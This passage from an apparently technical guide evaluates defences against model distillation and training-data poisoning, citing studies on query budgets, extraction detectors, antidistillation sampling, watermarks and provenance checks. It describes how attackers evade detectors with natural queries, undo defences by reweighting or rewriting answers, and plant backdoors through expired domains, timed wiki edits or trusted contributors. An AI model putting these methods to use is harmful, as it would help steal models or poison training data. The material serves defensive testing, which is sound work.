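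Model Leeching's fall of 5.4 points is too large to dismiss in this way, but it doesn't mean that extra answers harm an attacker, who can ignore them. An attacker would keep the best result obtained at or below each budget, which is 61.68% for all three budgets. On these figures, moving a limit anywhere between 100 and 10,000 answers would not change the accuracy of the best student.

The falls more likely come from the training than from the answers. With 10,000 queries, the share of repeated four-word sequences in the SeqKD student's responses rose from 12% to 46%, and a measure of how closely its responses resembled the victim's fell from 0.343 to 0.139. Liu, Zhao and colleagues did not tune their main training settings for each budget, and they kept the final version of every student without checking whether an earlier one was better. This makes the comparison between attacks fair, but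 an attacker who had paid for 10,000 answers would notice the repetition and change the settings.

How a flat curve bears on rate limits depends on the student's accuracy before extraction, which the paper doesn't report. It doesn't report the victim's accuracy either. If the student started at 50%, it learned nearly everything it was going to learn from the first 100 queries, and a limit would have to be extremely strict to matter. If it started at 61%, no attack produced a detectable improvement at any budget, so the experiment can't show whether a limit would help. The second case seems closer to the truth. The student was a capable model that its maker had already trained to follow instructions, and it would be surprising if 100 answers on mixed subjects had raised its score by ten points. But this is a guess, and testing the student before extraction would have settled the question.

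The experiment is also small compared with real campaigns, since sixteen million exchanges is 1,600 times its largest budget. Its queries covered a broad mix of topics, with 80% of the pool coming from questions people had put to chatbots, whereas the campaigns Anthropic describes concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Five of the six tests are multiple-choice, and none requires the student to use a tool or write a program. An attacker who wants a model that can program might get steady gains from each further million answers, and this benchmark would not detect them.

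Anthropic reports that, in its own research, distillation gave significant gains in such abilities with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected, but it does not publish a curve showing how the gains grew with the number of exchanges. If this finding is right, the large campaigns were already past the point where additional exchanges help most, and a limit that took away a third of their answers might have changed little.

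The kind of answer an attacker collects matters as well as the number. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal study of how skill in cyber attacks passes from one model to another. All the students started from the same pretrained model. Some learned only from what users normally see, such as final responses and summaries of the reasoning, while others also learned from the victim's exact reasoning. Two attackers with the same query budget can therefore end up with different students if only one can extract the reasoning. A tester needs a separate curve for each kind of answer that an attacker can realistically obtain.

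*Let Them Steal* (2026) presents a defence based on the idea that the query budget is the attacker's main constraint. This is plausible for a student model trained from scratch, or for one that must learn a narrow subject its earlier training barely covered. The benchmark gives some reason to doubt it for a student that is already capable, since the choice of queries and the training method changed the results more than the budget did. Any curve also goes out of date as attacks improve. Zhao and colleagues call for research into attacks that get more out of each query, partly to avoid query restrictions, and each success gives the attacker a better student for the same number of answers.

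### Detecting extraction traffic

No single limit suits both an honest heavy user and one of 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so providers try to detect extraction and restrict only the accounts involved. They can rarely detect extraction from one query. Anthropic's example is a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of coordinated accounts suggest extraction.

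Detectors therefore examine queries in batches. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, use a standard statistic called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A small language model turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists, and a function scores the similarity of any two queries. The detector then compares a batch of past honest queries, X, with a batch of incoming ones, Y:

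MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

If the incoming queries are like the honest ones, all three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. If extraction queries resemble one another but not the honest traffic, the result rises. For instance, averages of 0.3 within X, 0.5 within Y and 0.25 between them give a result of 0.3. To set the alarm threshold, the researchers compared honest batches with each other many times and chose the value that 95% of the results stayed below, so the detector needs no examples of attacks.

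In tests on 14 pairs of attack and honest traffic, with 1,500 queries per batch, the detector flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch containing only extraction queries. It flagged 93.7% of batches with 10% extraction queries and 59.0% of batches with 5%.

The accounts in Anthropic's February disclosure averaged 670 exchanges in total, so a typical one would never have filled a batch of 1,500. A provider therefore has to pool accounts instead of watching them one at a time, and detection then depends on the attacker's share of the batch. Pooling at random could dilute even a large campaign to below 5%. Pooling accounts that share a payment card or send their traffic at the same times should raise that share, so how well a detector can work also depends on the links found in the second step of the test.

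False alarms add up over batches, as an attacker's tries do. If each batch has a 0.3% chance of a false alarm and the alarms are independent, a customer who fills one batch a day has about an 8.6% chance of at least one false alarm in a month.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested the same detector and two older ones, PRADA and SEAT, against two of their attacks, using batches of 50 queries.

| Detector | QEDKS batches caught | SeqKD batches caught | Honest batches flagged |
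|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SEAT | 100% | 5% | 0% |
| PRADA | 0% | 5% | 25% |

MMD and SEAT detected every batch from QEDKS, whose generated queries share templates and focus on a few subjects. The SeqKD queries, most of which real people had typed, were largely indistinguishable from benign traffic.

The honest-traffic column deserves little weight because it covers only four batches. PRADA's 25% is a single false alarm, and zero alarms in four batches is compatible with a true rate of up to 53%. The attack columns cover 20 batches each, enough to show that MMD misses most SeqKD batches at this size. MMD might do better with larger batches. It caught every pure attack batch in the earlier study, where batches were 30 times as large, but many of the attack queries in that study came from a different source than the honest ones, such as encyclopaedia text rather than film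 reviews. Nobody has yet shown that a larger batch would help detect attack queries drawn from the same kind of conversation as the honest traffic.

What such a detector achieves depends on what the attacker loses by switching to natural queries. With the Llama models and 1,000 queries, the attacker loses nothing, because SeqKD's student was two points more accurate than QEDKS's. With a second pair of models, from the Qwen family, QEDKS's student scored 63.34% and SeqKD's 57.62%, so an attacker who switched to avoid the detectors would give up almost six points. A detector that attackers can evade may still reduce the harm if the methods they are left with are worse, and a tester can measure this by training students only on the queries that get past it. (The benchmark's other defences come up in "Measuring what a copied model can do".)

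Some real attackers send natural queries. The almost 300,000 requests in the table of campaigns began as questions from Moonshot customers who thought they were using its Kimi model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed the questions to Claude, showed the customers Claude's answers and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. A detector that looks only at the wording of queries would have found only genuine questions. Request metadata, internet addresses, payment details and timing are more promising in such cases, and Anthropic largely cites these signals in attributing the February campaigns.

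Once a detector has flagged an account, the provider can close it or give it a lower limit. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries among the measures that Anthropic now takes against persistent abusers. They belong to a larger package, which according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) has cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. ("Measuring the effect on real attackers after deployment" examines that figure.)

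The capacity formula gives a rough idea of what a lower limit for flagged accounts can contribute. If the detector flags a share t of the attacker's accounts, and the limit drops from r to s for those accounts, the average account collects

(1 − t) × r + t × s

answers a day. Suppose r is 1,000 and s is 50. If the detector flags 80% of the accounts, the average falls to 240, and the attacker who needed 534 accounts for 16 million answers in 30 days now needs 2,223. If it flags 5% of them, about the rate at which the best detectors in the benchmark caught SeqKD's natural-looking queries, the attacker needs 560, or 26 more than before.

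## Measuring what a copied model can do

The answers an attacker collects do harm only through the student model trained on them, so a tester has to train student models on answers collected with and without the control and compare what the models can do.

### Training with and without the control

1. Choose the model that the student will start from, and test it before it has seen any of the victim's answers.
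2. Collect one set of answers with the control off and another with it on, giving the attacker the same money and time for each. If the control alters answers, both sets can come from the same queries. If it is a rate limit, the second set is smaller, and the attacker decides which queries to give up.
3. Train new students on each set, all from the same starting model, and repeat the training with several random seeds.
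4. Let the attacker clean the answers, tune the training separately for each set, and add any further training it could afford.
5. Test every student on tasks that were not among the queries.

As before, let a be the student's score with the control off, b its score with the control on, and c the best score the attacker can reach without the victim. The share of the benefit of extraction that the attacker keeps despite the control is

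(b − c) / (a − c)

If a is 60%, b is 57% and c is 50%, the attacker keeps 70% of the benefit. *DistillGuard* instead reports b/a, which is 0.95 here. That ratio can be close to 1 even when the student learned nothing from the victim's answers. If c were 58%, a control that made the answers worthless would still get a ratio of 0.97. *DistillGuard* deliberately used a capable student, so some of its many ratios near 1 may reflect both how little the student had to learn and how little the defences prevented.

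### Ability and fidelity

A student's ability is how well it solves tasks, and its fidelity is how closely its answers match the victim's. For a classifier, ability is accuracy, and fidelity limits how far the student's accuracy can be from the victim's. If the victim is right on a share v of inputs and the student agrees with it on a share f, the student's accuracy is between v + f − 1 and 1 − |v − f|. For example, a student that agrees with a 95% accurate victim on 90% of emails is between 85% and 95% accurate.

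No such bound holds for written answers, because two models can solve the same problem in different words. Liu and colleagues, whose October 2026 benchmark supplied the query-budget results in the last section, measured ability and fidelity separately. Their measure of ability was average accuracy on six public tests. To measure fidelity, they gave both models 3,000 open-ended prompts and compared the answers using BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context. On their scale, identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score about 0. They also recorded what share of the four-word sequences in each answer repeated earlier ones.

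Two of their six attacks have not come up yet. LoRD repeatedly compares the student's own attempts with the victim's answers, and GAD trains the student against a second model that tries to tell its answers from the victim's. These are the results with 1,000 queries, Llama 3.3 as the victim and the smaller Llama 3.1 as the student:

| Attack | Ability | Fidelity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SODA | 61.12% | 0.338 | 12.2% |
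| SeqKD | 61.10% | 0.337 | 12.4% |
| Model Leeching | 61.05% | 0.073 | 5.5% |
| QEDKS | 59.10% | 0.349 | 11.9% |
| LoRD | 57.41% | 0.289 | 18.8% |
| GAD | 55.80% | 0.148 | 56.3% |

The methods rank differently on ability and fidelity. Model Leeching ties for first place on ability but comes last on fidelity, probably because it keeps only the answer from each response and discards the way the victim model explains it. QEDKS has the highest fidelity but only the fourth-highest ability.

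The average also hides differences between subjects. GAD has the lowest average but scored 86.05% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 77.48% for Model Leeching. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, GAD scored 35.10% and Model Leeching 63.35%. A rival who wanted a mathematics tutor would choose differently from one who wanted a general assistant, so a tester should measure the ability named in the claim.

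A rival building a competing product cares mainly about ability. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants a stand-in for the victim, for instance to practise attacks in private. But fidelity is poor evidence of how much a student learned unless the tester also measures it before extraction. The four attacks that Liu and colleagues tried with only 100 queries all produced students with a fidelity between 0.337 and 0.350. Most of that fidelity probably existed before extraction, since the same company made both models.

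### Defences that alter the answers

Some defences leave the attacker with as many answers as before but try to make them less useful for training. Liu and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling and two others: DOGe, which retrains the victim's final layer so that its answers are harder to learn from, and Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each answer before release. For these tests the victim was Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters and the student its 7-billion-parameter relative. The table gives the student's ability:

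| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | 56.79% | 56.55% | 57.28% |
| SODA | 57.68% | 58.26% | 57.48% | 57.09% |
| QEDKS | 63.34% | 59.83% | 63.77% | 62.56% |

Only one of the nine changes exceeds about one percentage point. Antidistillation sampling lowered the QEDKS student's ability by 3.5 points and its fidelity from 0.142 to −0.074, but barely affected the other two attacks. Each figure comes from a single training run, so even this result needs to be replicated.

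QEDKS is the best attack in every column. Judged by it, antidistillation sampling costs the attacker 3.5 points, Trace Rewriting 0.8, and DOGe nothing.

Withholding part of the answer can have a much larger effect. *DistillGuard* (March 2026) used Qwen3-14B as the victim and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student, with 10,000 prompts covering mathematics, programming and general instructions. Returning only the final answer, without the written-out reasoning, cut the student's score on 500 competition mathematics problems from 67.8% to 31.4%. Its programming score did not fall. A program contains most of the reasoning needed to write it, whereas the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't show how it was reached.

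The other defences in that study had little effect. Students trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4% in mathematics, slightly above the 67.8% scored without a defence. Another defence replaced 30% of the answers with deliberately wrong ones, which the provider's honest customers would also have received. The student's conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, but its programming score rose from 91.5% to 93.9%.

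The fall to 31.4% comes from a naive attacker, who asked each question once and trained on whatever came back. A student trained on thousands of answers without derivations may have learned to stop showing its work, which an attacker would notice immediately. The attacker could then have the student write its own derivation for each problem and keep those that reach the victim's answer. *DistillGuard* did not test such an attacker, so its result supports little more than a claim about naive copying of mathematical skill.

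### Output watermarks and rewritten answers

An output watermark is a signal that a provider places in a model's answers so that it can recognise a student trained on them. It is not meant to make the student worse, and none of the three watermarks that Liu and colleagues tested in the benchmark changed the Qwen student's ability by more than 0.7 percentage points.

To be useful, a watermark must give a clearly stronger signal in students trained on marked answers than in students trained on unmarked ones. The test for the Radioactivity watermark produces a p-value, the probability of a signal at least this strong in a student that never saw marked text. For QEDKS students, the p-value was about 0.000000025 after training on marked answers and about 0.000000026 after training on unmarked ones. The test would therefore have indicated copying equally strongly in both cases, and a tester who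 had trained only the first student would have reported that the watermark worked.

The other two watermarks did no better. ADFP gave a signal of zero for SeqKD and SODA students, whether or not they were trained on marked answers. GINSEW's signal rose when QEDKS students were trained on marked answers, but stayed weaker than the signal from a SODA student trained on unmarked answers.

DuFFin, the last of the ten defences, is meant to detect copying without marking anything. It measures how often a suspect model's answers to 508 multiple-choice questions match the victim's. Three extracted students matched the victim on 25.2%, 25.4% and 46.7% of questions, while four models not extracted from it matched on 27.8% to 70.5%. In a random pair of one extracted and one unextracted model, the extracted one has the higher score only one time in six, which is worse than chance. The comparison is hard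 because three of the four unextracted models come from the victim's own maker, but a provider would need to tell such models from extracted ones before accusing anybody.

Attackers can also try to remove a watermark by rewriting the answers before training. Liu and colleagues tested two such adapted attacks on the Llama models. One paraphrases each answer with a model called DIPPER, and the other translates it from English into French and back. They then trained SeqKD students on the result, with these effects on ability:

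| Answers used for training | ADFP | GINSEW | Radioactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked | 60.29% | 56.31% | 58.05% |
| Watermarked, then paraphrased | 56.67% | 56.17% | 56.05% |
| Watermarked, then back-translated | 48.86% | 51.11% | 48.62% |

Back-translation lowered the student model's ability by 5 to 11 percentage points and reduced its fidelity from between 0.325 and 0.377 to between 0.035 and 0.088. Paraphrasing reduced ability much less but roughly halved fidelity.

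Only Radioactivity weakened in the expected way. Its p-value was 0.309 for the student trained on marked answers, 0.528 after paraphrasing and 0.797 after back-translation, compared with 0.901 for a student that had seen no marked answers. However, 0.309 is well above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the provider could not have detected this student even without rewriting. In this experiment, the attacker did best by not rewriting the answers. The table shows what the attacker loses by rewriting, but testing whether rewriting defeats a working watermark would require one that survives ordinary training.

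### Students that choose what to learn from

Most of these experiments gave every collected answer equal weight. In *The Distillation Game* (May 2026), Allouah lets the attacker weight them by usefulness. The attacker keeps a small set of problems with known solutions and estimates, for each answer, how far a training step on it would reduce the student's error on that set. If this estimated value is v, the answer gets a weight proportional to

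exp(η × v)

where η sets how selective the attacker is. With η at zero all answers count equally. With η at 1, three answers with values of 2, 1 and 0 get about 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight. In practice this mostly discards answers that the defence has spoiled, such as those that break off into one endlessly repeated word.

The victim was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and the student Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Allouah compared antidistillation sampling with a cheaper defence, Product-of-Experts, which blends the victim's word probabilities with those of a small model standing in for the student. The blend makes the victim avoid wording that only a stronger model would have chosen. Each student score is an average over three training runs:

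| Test and defence | Victim's accuracy | Passive student | Adapted student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, none | 87% | 57% | 57% |
| GSM8K, antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% |
| GSM8K, Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% |
| MATH, none | 62% | 15% | 15% |
| MATH, antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% |
| MATH, Product-of-Experts | 60% | 9% | 13% |

On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling appears to lower a passive student's accuracy by 23 percentage points, but it lowers an adapted student's by only 5. It also reduces accuracy for honest users by 5 points and nearly triples the victim model's response time. Reweighting made no difference to students trained on undefended answers, so the adapted student's gain comes from undoing the defence and not from better training in general.

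The evidence from MATH, a harder set of problems, is weaker. For Product-of-Experts, the passive score has a standard error of 2.9 points, so the 4-point gap between the two students could easily be chance. Both tests give only a lower bound on what an attacker could recover, because the attacker in these tests sent no extra queries and rewrote nothing.

### Full reasoning against summaries

Providers of reasoning models commonly show users a summary instead of the model's full reasoning. In Anthropic's measurements, student models trained on full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs to fix, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

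If each figure comes from one pass through the 500 problems, the true gap could be somewhere between 3 and 14 points, rather than the measured 8.6, from sampling error alone. How much protection the gap represents depends on the student's score before extraction. Students trained on summaries would have kept 58% of the benefit if that score was 60%, but 17% if it was 70%.

The benchmark has known faults. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the whole set, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests affect both groups of students, so they are unlikely to have created the gap, but they may have narrowed it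 by lowering the better students' scores. Memorized solutions are a bigger concern, because full reasoning might pass them on more completely than a summary does.

Even so, the experiment helps show how much a reported drop in reasoning extraction would limit a copied model. In an internal test with automated attackers, OpenAI found that attempts to recover a model's hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Anthropic's reported cut of 90 to 99% is also in the reasoning tokens that attackers extract, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Attackers who lose access to the reasoning can still use summaries, so on Anthropic's figures, blocking every attempt to extract reasoning would lower the student's score only from 80.4% to 71.8%.

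### Further training can close the gap

After training a model on another model's answers, developers usually go on to reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable solutions and is trained to make successful attempts more likely. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that testing the copied model before this stage can make a defence against copying look better than it is.

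The first experiments compared reinforcement learning with distillation on mathematics problems. In almost every model tested, reinforcement learning alone produced better students than distillation alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning did best. Distillation makes a student more likely to solve a hard problem at least once in many attempts, which gives reinforcement learning a success to reinforce. A student that goes from never solving a problem to solving it 1% of the time is hardly more accurate, but it now has a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts.

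The next experiment tested antidistillation sampling on a very small student, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. The researchers set the defence to three strengths, which lowered the victim's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. All three made the student worse straight after distillation. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder settings had almost caught up with a student trained on undefended answers. They also outperformed a student that had received reinforcement learning alone. This last comparison is essential because it rules out the possibility that the gap closed merely because reinforcement learning made the victim's answers irrelevant. The strongest setting did lasting damage to the student, but only by making the victim nearly useless to everyone.

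Javaheri and colleagues then gave a weak model the summary and final answer for each problem and had it write out a plausible full derivation. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama student on these reconstructions. This student did worse than one trained on the victim's real reasoning, but after both went through reinforcement learning, they performed about equally on the two harder sets of problems. The result was similar when the answers came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers had obtained those models' real reasoning through a flaw that they reported to the providers. For Gemini Flash 3.6 they had only the reconstructions, because Google had already fixed the flaw.

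This casts some doubt on how long the 8.6-point gap in Anthropic's experiment would last. Javaheri and colleagues list an evaluation in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report among those that measure students immediately after distillation. But the students they trained with reinforcement learning had at most 3 billion parameters, and all their tests were in mathematics. On GSM8K, the easier set left out of their main comparison, reconstructed reasoning sometimes made the student forget more than real reasoning did. Repairing software takes many steps and offers fewer easy ways to check an attempt, so the gap there may be harder to close.

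Reinforcement learning also takes more computing power than any other part of this later training. A defence that made the attacker do twice as much of it would have some value even if the final scores were equal. Testers should therefore record the computing power each student needed to reach its score.

### What counts as breaking a defence

In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (June 2026), Libon and colleagues in effect treat a defence as broken when a student model trained on defended answers does about as well as one trained on undefended answers. The verdict applies to one query budget, one data budget and one interface. They set no numerical threshold for how close the two students' performance must be, and describe their own results with phrases such as "near-complete recovery".

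Applying the definition to Allouah's results shows why the student's missing score without the victim matters. Against antidistillation sampling on GSM8K, the adapted student reached 91% of the undefended student's score. If the student would have scored 40% without the victim, it kept 69% of the benefit. The definition allows readers to call the defence either broken or a partial success.

The definition of recovery gives the wrong result when extraction doesn't improve the student model. A student that scores 61% before extraction, 61% after training on undefended answers and 61% after training on defended ones would count as fully recovered. A tester must therefore first establish that training on undefended answers clearly raises the student's score.

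This definition can also miss a failure that matters to the owner. Suppose a rival needs a model that scores 70% on SWE-bench Verified to win customers. A student trained on summaries scores 71.8%, which is enough for the rival. Under this definition, the summaries still count as a successful defence because a student trained on full reasoning scores 80.4%.

Libon and colleagues measure an attacker's effort only in queries and prompts, not counting any of the attacker's own computing. That rule allows unlimited reinforcement learning, but their experiments did not include it, so a defence that survived them might still be broken by an attack the rule allows. Unlimited computing also raises c, since the attacker could use it to train a better model without the victim.

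Their rule for the query budget is more useful. It gives the attacker at least as many queries as an honest customer would need. If each query has a 70% chance of a correct answer, a customer needs on average 1/0.7, or about 1.43, queries per question. An attacker with 5,231 questions should then get about 7,470 queries. This assumes that customers recognise wrong answers as reliably as an attacker who holds the solutions, but many customers will miss some of them.

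The owner's original claim avoids most of these difficulties because it already contains a threshold. A control fails if the stated attacker's best student, after as much training as possible within the attacker's budget, reaches that threshold more often than the claim allows. The share of the benefit kept is worth reporting too, because it shows how close a failed control came to working.

### Judging a rate limit by the student

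Testing a rate limit means comparing student models trained on fewer answers with ones trained on more. It is an open question whether reinforcement learning also closes the gap between them, because Javaheri and colleagues studied altered and summarised answers, not a shortage of good ones. Their explanation suggests that it could, since a student may need only enough examples to start solving hard problems occasionally.

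Suppose a limit cuts an attacker from 50,000 answers to 5,000, with these invented scores:

| Training | 5,000 answers | 50,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation only | 40% | 52% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 61% | 63% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 55% | 55% |

A tester who stopped after distillation would conclude that the query limit lowers the student's ability by 12 percentage points. An attacker who can do the further training loses only 2 points and keeps three quarters of the benefit of extraction. Testers should therefore plot ability against query budget using fully trained students, at least at the two budgets the claim compares.

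A query limit may do more when combined with a defence that alters answers. Libon and colleagues undid antidistillation sampling partly by resubmitting questions that had been answered wrongly, and a limit that left no room for second attempts would make that harder. The limit would not stop an attacker from deleting repeated passages, which needs no extra queries and accounted for much of the recovery.

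Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, argue against limiting or banning an identified attacker, because doing so warns the attacker, who can cheaply switch to new accounts. Under their defence, the provider keeps answering but changes the style of the reasoning, for example by adding digressions or false starts. The attacker then pays for data that trains a poor student model and finds out only afterwards. An attacker who trained a small trial student every few thousand answers would find out much sooner. The defence also relies on a detector that their study does not cover, and any honest customer it flagged by mistake would get the digressions too. A tester could compare this defence with limits and bans by giving the same attacker the same budget against each and checking which produces the weaker student.

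## Testing provenance checks on training data

Provenance checks are meant to keep poisoned data out of a training set by examining the data's history, whereas filters examine the data itself. A tester must determine how many poisoned records still reach training by each route open to an attacker, and whether that many are enough to plant a backdoor.

The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI wrote with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) recommends it to federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. *AI Data Security* covers hashes, digital signatures, trusted sources and records of every change, each of which proves something different.

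### What each mechanism proves

A developer who compares hashes keeps a downloaded file only if its hash matches the one in the publisher's list. With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, so a match shows that the file hasn't changed since the publisher computed the hash. A match doesn't show who made the file or what happened to it before then. The developer must also get the publisher's hash from a place where the attacker can't change it, because an attacker who can replace both the file and the hash can make them match.

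A hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes hashes published for LAION-5B, a list of about five billion captioned images. These hashes were computed from the text of each image's address and caption, but not from the image, so an attacker could have replaced every picture without changing any hash.

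One hash can cover a whole dataset if the developer arranges the records in a Merkle tree. The pipeline in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) hashes each sound recording's identifier, label and files together. It then combines the hashes in pairs, repeating this until only one hash, the root, remains. Changing one label changes the root, and the training program stops if the root is wrong. Checking one record against the root takes about log₂ N hashes for N records, or about 20 for a million.

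A digital signature adds evidence of the data's origin. The signer signs the data with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes, but if the key has been stolen, that person may not be the expected signer. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise signing the original data and having whoever revises it sign the new version.

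An approved-source list restricts collection to named sites, suppliers or contributors. Checking a record against the list shows that it came from a listed source, but not that the same people still control that source. For example, a domain stays on the list after its registration lapses and a stranger buys it.

A processing log records hashes of the input and output of each step, such as resizing or labelling. If every step signs its entry, the log shows that the output of one step reached the next unchanged, and an investigator can find the step where an unexplained change occurred. The log does not show that any step processed the data correctly. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that verifies such signed claims before it admits a dataset or model to training.

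None of these mechanisms proves that the content is harmless. A contributor to the luggage dataset could photograph a knife with a yellow sticker, label the photo "umbrella", sign the file and submit it through an approved account. The file would pass every check, with a matching hash, a valid signature, a listed source and a complete log.

### Four routes into the training set

Each mechanism stops some kinds of poisoning and has no effect on others.

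| Route | Hash | Signature | Approved-source list | Processing log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker alters a file after listing | Stops it, if the hash covers the content | Stops it, if the signature covers the content | No effect, since the address is already on the list | No effect, since the change precedes the first step |
| Attacker edits a page just before a snapshot | No effect | No effect | No effect on an approved site | Helps only if it records edit times and the developer holds back recent edits |
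| Attacker submits data through a trusted source | No effect | Identifies the key, but doesn't stop the data | Keeps out strangers only | Helps with removal afterwards |
| Supplier or its model is compromised | Stops only tampering after the hash | Stops only tampering after signing | No effect until the developer removes the supplier | Can expose tampering between logged steps |

Carlini and colleagues use the term split-view poisoning for changing files after a dataset has listed them, because the dataset's maintainer and its users then see different content at the same address. They looked up the domains in each of ten image datasets and priced the expired ones. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of the images in any one of the datasets, which for LAION-400M is about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each. Even on the day COYO-700M came out, domains that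 could be bought for under $1,000 in total hosted 0.1% of its images, because collecting the dataset had taken nearly a year and some owners had let their registrations lapse.

The researchers also checked that people still downloaded these lists. They bought six domains from each dataset, served no images, and logged the requests. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To measure the effect on a model, they replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and kept the captions unchanged. The trained model misclassified the chosen picture in 60% of attacks. They looked for signs that anyone had already poisoned a public dataset this way and found none.

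Checking each downloaded image against a hash of the original stops this attack completely, so the NSA guidance tells curators to publish hashes of the raw data and downloaders to discard whatever fails to match. But a published hash gives no protection if the download program doesn't check it. When the researchers began, only two of the ten datasets had hashes of their images, and for each of those two, only one of the six most popular download scripts checked the hashes. Six more datasets now publish hashes, and the most widely used download tool has an option to check them. A conformance test should confirm that this option is switched on.

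Hashes don't detect frontrunning, in which an attacker edits a page just before a snapshot, because the publisher computes them after the poisoned text is in place. English Wikipedia takes snapshots of its articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict the time of an article's snapshot to within about 30 minutes. An attacker can make an edit shortly before then, and the snapshot keeps it even if a moderator reverses it an hour later. The researchers estimated from past editing records that this could poison 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They made no edits, and acknowledge that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

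The defence is to force attackers to keep their edits in place for longer. If Wikipedia copied its articles in random order over 24 hours, and moderators took 2.5 hours on average to notice vandalism, about 90% of the targeted articles would be copied without the malicious edit (1 − 2.5/24). Holding each copy for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release would catch about 90% of the edits that moderators eventually reverse, compared with 50% if each copy were held for five minutes. Neither measure helps against an edit that no moderator recognises as malicious.

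An attacker who submits data through a trusted source does not need to rely on timing. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data, the examples used to adjust a trained model, from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, 2025) add that standard security practice does not fully cover insiders or attackers who falsely use a trusted name in a data repository. Signatures can still help after an attack, because a developer who finds one bad record can remove everything signed with the same key.

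Data crawled from the open web often has no trusted source, and NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge that it has no original curated version to hash. They suggest, for example, accepting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. They say organisations without the resources for proper checking should avoid web-crawled datasets until better infrastructure exists.

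A compromised supplier can pass on poison through a dataset, a finished model, or model-generated text. Esfandiari and colleagues doubt that signing models is enough, since some models learn from other models' answers and so inherit their poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted poison in model-generated data. The poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. They recommend examining the trained model as well as the data.

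Even if a supplier publishes its training data, a user can't verify the supplier's claim about that data just by retraining the model. According to *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026), this is because training the same large model twice on the same data gives different parameters. *PoTS* (2025) proposes a protocol in which an auditor checks individual training steps against the declared data, with each check taking about a third as long as the step itself. This could expose a supplier who secretly added poison during training, but it couldn't help if the declared data already contained the poison.

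### The planted-poison test

A tester can measure all this by planting harmless poisoned data in a copy of the pipeline. The copy must be isolated so that neither the data nor the models trained on it can reach anyone else. The test has six steps.

1. Choose a harmless backdoor. Souly and colleagues trained models to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words, which is easy to score and endangers nobody. For the luggage classifier, the tester could make it mistake mugs for hats. The stand-in should be about as hard to learn as the behaviour the owner fears, or the test will give the wrong threshold.

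2. Plant the poison by every route. The tester swaps some files after the list and its hashes are final, edits a private copy of a wiki just before its snapshot, submits records through a genuine contributor's account, and adds others to a supplier's delivery before the supplier signs it. Each route gets its own trigger, such as a differently coloured sticker, so that one trained model can show which routes worked. A separate register lists the planted records. Any mark inside them could give them away to the check.

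3. Count what the pipeline admits at each stage, with the check on and off. Ordinary cleaning also removes some records, and the tester should not credit the check with those. Nor should she assume that cleaning helps. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), one standard filter accepted poisoned documents from two attacks more often than their clean versions, because the poison made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers.

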